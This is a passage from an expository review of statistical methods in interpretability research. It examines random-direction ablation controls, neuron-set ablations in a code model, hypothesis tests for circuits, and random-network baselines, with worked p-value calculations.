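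The paper's eight primary tests cover two tasks, two models and two kinds of control. The first kind of control is 500 random directions, so the smallest attainable p-value is 1/501, or 0.001996, which the paper rounds to 0.002. The second is 200 random directions chosen to capture about as much of the activations' variance as the probe's direction does, so the minimum is 1/201, or 0.004975. If the probe's direction beats every control in all eight tests, Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, which gives 8/501 = 0.016. After the four tests with 500 directions, it multiplies the first p-value from the tests with 200 directions by four, which gives 4/201 = 0.0199. Both figures agree with the paper's statement that all corrected values are at or below 0.02.

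The random directions probably match the probes' directions only loosely in variance. The procedure draws 10,000 random directions and keeps the 200 closest to the target in variance, accepting wider gaps when too few fall within the intended 20%. Most of the probes' directions capture tens of times as much variance as a typical random direction. Even if all of a layer's variance lay along a single axis, fewer than one random direction in a million would capture more than 25 times the average. A target with 30 times the average would therefore have almost no close matches among the 10,000.

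The size of the effects is also uncertain. The paper gives accuracy drops of 19% and 32% for two of the parity tests, but elsewhere gives a maximum drop of 4.9% from removing one direction in any parity model.

### A significant direction need not be a necessary one

Researchers often treat a large drop in a model's accuracy after an ablation as evidence that the model depended on the information the probe decoded, and a drop near zero as evidence that it didn't. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the information. *Refit the Probe* checks this by fitting a new probe to the ablated activations. In the first layer of a transformer trained on brackets, the old and new probes both had 1.000 accuracy. In the last layer of a Mamba trained on parity, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the ablation and 0.988 after it.

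Suppose a layer has two activations that both hold the same value y, so that h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), but a new probe can still read y exactly from the second activation. The model fails if later layers use only the first activation, but its output doesn't change if they use only the second. The layer still contains y in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs y.

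Beating 500 random directions shows that the model is unusually sensitive to the loss of this direction. To test whether it needs the information, the paper removes many directions:

1. Fit a probe and remove its direction from the activations.
2. Fit another probe to what remains, and remove that direction too.
3. Continue until no linear probe does better than chance, or until a limit of 100 directions.
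4. Remove all these directions while the model is running, and measure the drop in accuracy.
5. Do the same with an equal number of random directions.

The table gives some of the results, averaged over four trained copies of each model. The loss is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappears.

| Task and model | Directions removed | Loss, probes' directions | Loss, random directions |
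|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | about 96 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba | about 72 | 46% | 0% |
| Brackets, transformer | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 93% | 59% |
| Brackets, LSTM (a recurrent network) | 32 | 57% | 28% |

On parity, removing one direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%, according to the paper's main account. A researcher who removed only one direction could therefore have concluded that the model hardly used the information the probe detected. In the bracket results, the 93% drop means little without the 59% drop from the random control, because removing any 100 of 128 directions destroys most of a layer.

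The 46% for Mamba covers four copies of the model. In one of them, removing 23 directions lowered a new probe's score to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but the model lost no accuracy. This null result is much more informative than one from removing a single direction, because the paper first confirmed that linear probes could no longer detect parity in that layer. A non-linear trace of parity could still have survived.

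The comparison gives no p-value because it uses average drops and doesn't rank the target among random sets of directions. In most of the small models, the search also reached its limit before the probe fell to chance. In the LSTM trained on parity, a new probe still had 86% accuracy after 100 directions were removed. Random directions also capture less variance than fitted ones, so they are a weak baseline.

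The paper also reports tests on larger pretrained models after fine-tuning, where testing a single direction could mislead either way. In the last layer of a 24-layer Mamba, a probe read parity with 98% accuracy, but removing its direction lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.02%. That direction carried no more variance than a random one, so removing it barely changed the activations. Removing about 255 directions near the end of the same model lowered its accuracy by 89%, compared with 1.3% for random directions. On the bracket task, the probe was most accurate in the last layer, but removing its direction there lowered the model's accuracy by 0.7%, compared with 46% four layers earlier. A researcher who chose the layer by the probe's accuracy would therefore have tested the model where the removal had the least effect.

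### Sets of neurons

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tested whether sets of neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, affect how it handles specific elements of Python. For the `for` loop, he measured each neuron's average activation at the word "for" when it starts a loop, and subtracted its average when the word has another role, such as part of a comment or string. He then divided the difference by the neuron's ordinary spread. The 5% of neurons with the largest values, 7,373 out of 147,456, are the loop's *carriers*.

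Wilam tested the carriers by setting them to zero and measuring the rise in loss at positions where Python's grammar determines the next token. He could do this for 16 constructs, and he compared each set of carriers with 320 random sets of the same size at three stages of training.

| Tokens seen in training | Constructs whose carriers beat all 320 random sets | Constructs above the random average | Sign test across constructs | Median loss beyond the random average |
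|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 2 of 16 | 12 of 16 | p = 0.038 | 0.06 nats |
| 83.9 billion | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 | p = 0.002 | 0.25 nats |
| 2,034 billion | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 | p = 0.002 | 0.40 nats |

(A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. An extra 0.40 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about a third. The medians and the sign tests come from a run with 200 random sets.)

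With 16 tests, Holm's correction requires at least 319 random sets for constructs with the minimum p-value to stay significant at 0.05, so 320 are just enough. At each of the two later stages, only eight constructs remained significant after correction. A ninth would also have passed if only one random set had matched it, so at least two must have matched each of the others.

For some constructs the effect was very large. Removing the carriers of `try` at the end of training raised the loss by 5.95 nats more than removing an average random set did. The loss before the removal was 0.088 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 92% for the correct token. Afterward, the typical probability was about 0.2% or less.

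Wilam found that a few random sets also did great damage, because they included neurons on which much of the model depends. This gave the random effects a long tail at the two later stages. The standard deviation of these effects kept growing as he drew more sets, because more draws produced rarer cases of severe damage. He therefore didn't express the carriers' effect as a number of standard deviations.

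Ranks depend on how often random sets do severe damage, not on how severe it is. A random set of 5% of the neurons has a 5% chance of including any given neuron. If removing one particular neuron wrecked the model's predictions, about 16 of the 320 random sets would contain it. If removing the carriers did real but lesser damage, their p-value would then be about 17/321, or 0.053, and drawing more random sets wouldn't bring it below about 0.05.

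This is a good reason to base the main claim on results across constructs, as Wilam does. His sign test counts the constructs whose carriers do more damage than the average random set. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability of 12 or more out of 16 would be 0.038, and of 14 or more, 0.002. The long tail makes this test conservative. A few very damaging random sets pull the average up, so most random sets fall below it, and an unremarkable set of carriers would exceed it less than half the time.

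The test also assumes that the 16 constructs are independent, which is harder to defend. Carriers are concentrated among neurons that serve many constructs, so the 14 successes may partly be the same success counted several times. This also affects how the individual results are interpreted. If the constructs were independent and their carriers were no different from random sets, two or more of the 16 would beat all 320 random sets in only about one in 900 experiments. Shared neurons would make such joint successes more common.

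Removing the carriers may also do more damage because they are more active. In a smaller run with 20 random sets per construct, Wilam chose carriers by a cruder measure that doesn't correct for a neuron's usual activity at each kind of position. Removing these carriers raised the final loss by 0.73 nats more than the random average, compared with 0.40 for the original carriers. He concludes that ablation does more damage when the removed neurons have larger activations. A control set matched on activity would show how much of the 0.40 remains once activity is accounted for.

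### Circuits against random circuits

A *circuit* is a part of a model that supposedly does a particular task on its own. Researchers usually describe it as a network of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, joined by edges that show which outputs feed into which later parts. To run a circuit alone, they replace the activations passing along edges outside the circuit with zeros or with activations from an altered input. For a model completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", the altered input might replace 1973 with 1901, which removes the need for a number above 73.

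Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits this way. Two came from transformers that a compiler had built from short programs, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models and handle these tasks:

- *Induction*: repeating a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.
- *Indirect objects*: completing "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
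- *Greater-than*: completing the sentence about the war with a later year.
- *Docstrings*: predicting the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

Their test of *sufficiency* uses a statistic called *faithfulness*, which measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the full model's. They draw 100 random circuits of a chosen size, built from random paths between input and output, and count how many are less faithful than the candidate. The null hypothesis is that the proportion of all random circuits that are less faithful than the candidate is below q, which they set to 0.9. They calculate the p-value from the binomial distribution.

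With 100 random circuits and a level of 0.05, the binomial test rejects when at most four of them are as faithful as the candidate. The add-one test rejects in the same cases, since 5/101 is just under 0.05, but the two tests have different null hypotheses. The add-one test assumes that an unremarkable candidate would be exchangeable with the random circuits. The binomial test's null hypothesis is that at least 10% of random circuits are as faithful as this particular candidate. Only the random circuits have to be drawn at random, so the binomial result is valid even if the researcher found the candidate by a long search. The binomial test amounts to an upper confidence limit for the tail probability.

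The p-values are therefore not comparable. If none of the 100 random circuits matches the candidate, the add-one p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, while the binomial p-value is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. The binomial p-value is smaller because that test rejects a more extreme hypothesis.

Raising q makes the test stricter, as this table for 100 random circuits and a level of 0.05 shows.

| q | Claim that a significant result supports | Matches allowed |
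|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The candidate beats more than half of random circuits | 41 or fewer |
| 0.9 | It beats more than 90% | 4 or fewer |
| 0.95 | It beats more than 95% | 1 or none |
| 0.97 | It beats more than 97% | none |
| 0.99 | It beats more than 99% | impossible to establish |

For q = 0.99, at least 299 random circuits are needed, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is the first power below 0.05.

The size of the random circuits also affects the result, because larger ones more often contain the whole candidate and should then do about as well. Shi and colleagues suggest accounting for this when choosing q. If 20% of the random circuits contain the candidate, q should be at most 0.8. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the edges.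 For induction, the decline at larger sizes roughly followed the chance that a random circuit contained the candidate, as expected if that circuit did the task.

A second test removes the candidate circuit and compares the damage with that from removing random circuits of the same size. Removing each of the four circuits from trained models did significantly more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed the test when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model. Damage also proved an unreliable measure, because for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, replacing every edge in the model with activations from an altered input did less damage than replacing only the circuit's edges. This anomaly disappeared when zeros were used instead of those activations.

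### Stricter tests of the same circuits

Shi and colleagues also designed tests for three properties of a perfect circuit. *Equivalence* means that the circuit and the full model each outperform the other on about half the inputs. *Independence* means that, once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's. *Minimality* means that the circuit has no unnecessary edges.

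| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Indirect objects | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstrings | fail | fail | unclear |

The compiled circuits perform identically to their models, so they meet the equivalence criterion by construction. The other circuits are far from meeting it, outperforming the full model on only 3% to 24% of inputs. The docstring circuit passes the minimality test in the paper's main results but fails it in the appendix, where fewer than half of its edges are distinguishable from the random ones.

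The minimality test compares an edge in a circuit with edges that don't matter. Because researchers don't know which edges those are, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, assume that it is useless, and measure the effect of removing one of its edges. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit, to build the reference distribution. An edge counts as unnecessary if the test rejects the hypothesis that it matters more than 90% of these added edges do. Starting with the least important edges, they could remove about half of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of the indirect-object circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

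The independence test shuffles one set of scores and computes the p-value as r/n instead of (r+1)/(n+1). The reported p-value for the greater-than circuit is therefore 0.000, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. The add-one formula would hardly change the conclusion unless there were very few shuffles.

A more serious problem is that a circuit passes this test when the result is *not* significant, so a weak test is easy to pass. The induction circuit, the only circuit from a trained model that passed, had a p-value of 0.669 on a data set of 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests of independence and equivalence miss a real difference.

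### Circuits that damage every task

A circuit can beat random circuits on the task it was found on and still be just as important for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this in five language models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much every unit contributed to the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consists of the units kept for at least half of the examples. They did this with whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks as the units, and again with individual neurons, using two methods of estimating contributions, EAP-IG and RelP.

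They measured *consistency* as the share of each example's top units that belong to the task's circuit. To measure *specificity*, they compared the fall in accuracy after removing each task's own circuit with the falls after removing the circuits of the other five tasks.

| Units | Method | Median consistency | Extra fall in accuracy from the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
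| Heads and blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Removing a circuit of attention heads and feed-forward blocks usually did much more damage than removing random components of the same number and type, so most of these circuits would look important in a test against random controls. But with circuits found by EAP-IG, removing the addition circuit harmed addition hardly more than removing another task's circuit did. The circuits overlapped substantially. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward blocks.

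The neuron circuits were far more specific, but most of the neurons that mattered for one example of a task didn't recur in other examples. Li and Subramani tried sparse autoencoder features in one model, where the results were similar to those for neurons.

The random control comes from outside the circuit and should contain the same mix of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which is impossible when the circuit includes most of the model's blocks. Gemma-2-2B has 26 feed-forward blocks, and a circuit with 10% of the model's components has about 23 members. In the circuits that EAP-IG identified in the Gemma models, over 90% of the members were feed-forward blocks. If a circuit contains 20 of the 26 blocks, only six remain for the control, too few to match the circuit's composition.

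Circuits from other tasks are a more demanding control than random circuits, but a significant result for specificity would require at least 19 other tasks, and there were only five. The circuits also depend on the method used to find them. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits), the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average.

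### Random networks

All the tests so far keep the trained model and randomize what the researcher does to it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes randomizing the model instead. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis tested many locations without correcting for their number.

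The corresponding test for a neural network reruns the whole interpretability method on networks that cannot have learned anything:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record the statistic, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Make n networks with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Apply the complete method to each, including the fitting of a new probe.
4. Count r, the number of random networks whose statistic is at least as large, and compute (r+1)/(n+1).

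The p-value is (r+1)/(n+1), as in the patch test, but n and r now count networks. With 100 random copies, as in the paper's experiment on film reviews, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. The copies need no training, so most of the added computation comes from running the method 100 more times.

When a trained network is compared with untrained, random networks, the null hypothesis is that they give the same kind of result. Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained layer with 80% accuracy. If 30 of 100 random networks also allow a probe with at least 80% accuracy, the p-value for the probe's accuracy is 31/101, or about 0.31. The accuracy is then no evidence that training taught the model about sentiment, since random mixtures of the input words can carry as much information. The model may still depend on the direction the probe found. If removing that direction does more damage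 than removing any of 500 random directions, the p-value for the direction is 1/501, which is evidence that it matters to this model.

Rerunning the whole method also deals with selection, because every random network gets the same search as the trained one.

Random networks are a poor control when the statistic is a drop in accuracy. A network with random weights performs at about chance, so removing a direction can hardly make it worse. Almost any real drop in the trained network will then exceed the drops in all 100 random networks, and a p-value of 1/101 shows little more than that the trained network performed above chance before the direction was removed.

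*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists milder alternatives for cases like this. The researcher can randomize one block and leave the rest as trained, randomly rotate a layer's activations, or use an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. Comparing the model with an early checkpoint tests what it learned later, while randomizing one block tests what that block contributes. According to the paper, passing the test with random weights is a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of a trained network may all pass.

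Wilam chose the prompts twice and compared the two resulting profiles of neurons for each construct. The typical cosine between the profiles was at least 0.98 in trained versions of the model, and 0.71 and 0.72 in two versions with random weights, so even untrained networks gave fairly repeatable profiles. The gap between trained and random versions is wide, but with only two random networks the p-value can't be lower than (0+1)/(2+1) = 1/3.

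Probes on the same model gave clearer evidence that training had made a difference. They classified whether a word such as "for" was playing its grammatical role or merely appearing in the text, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy. On an untrained network, their median accuracy was 65% using the activations passed between layers and 80% using the neurons. At the first trained checkpoint, the median was 99.8%.
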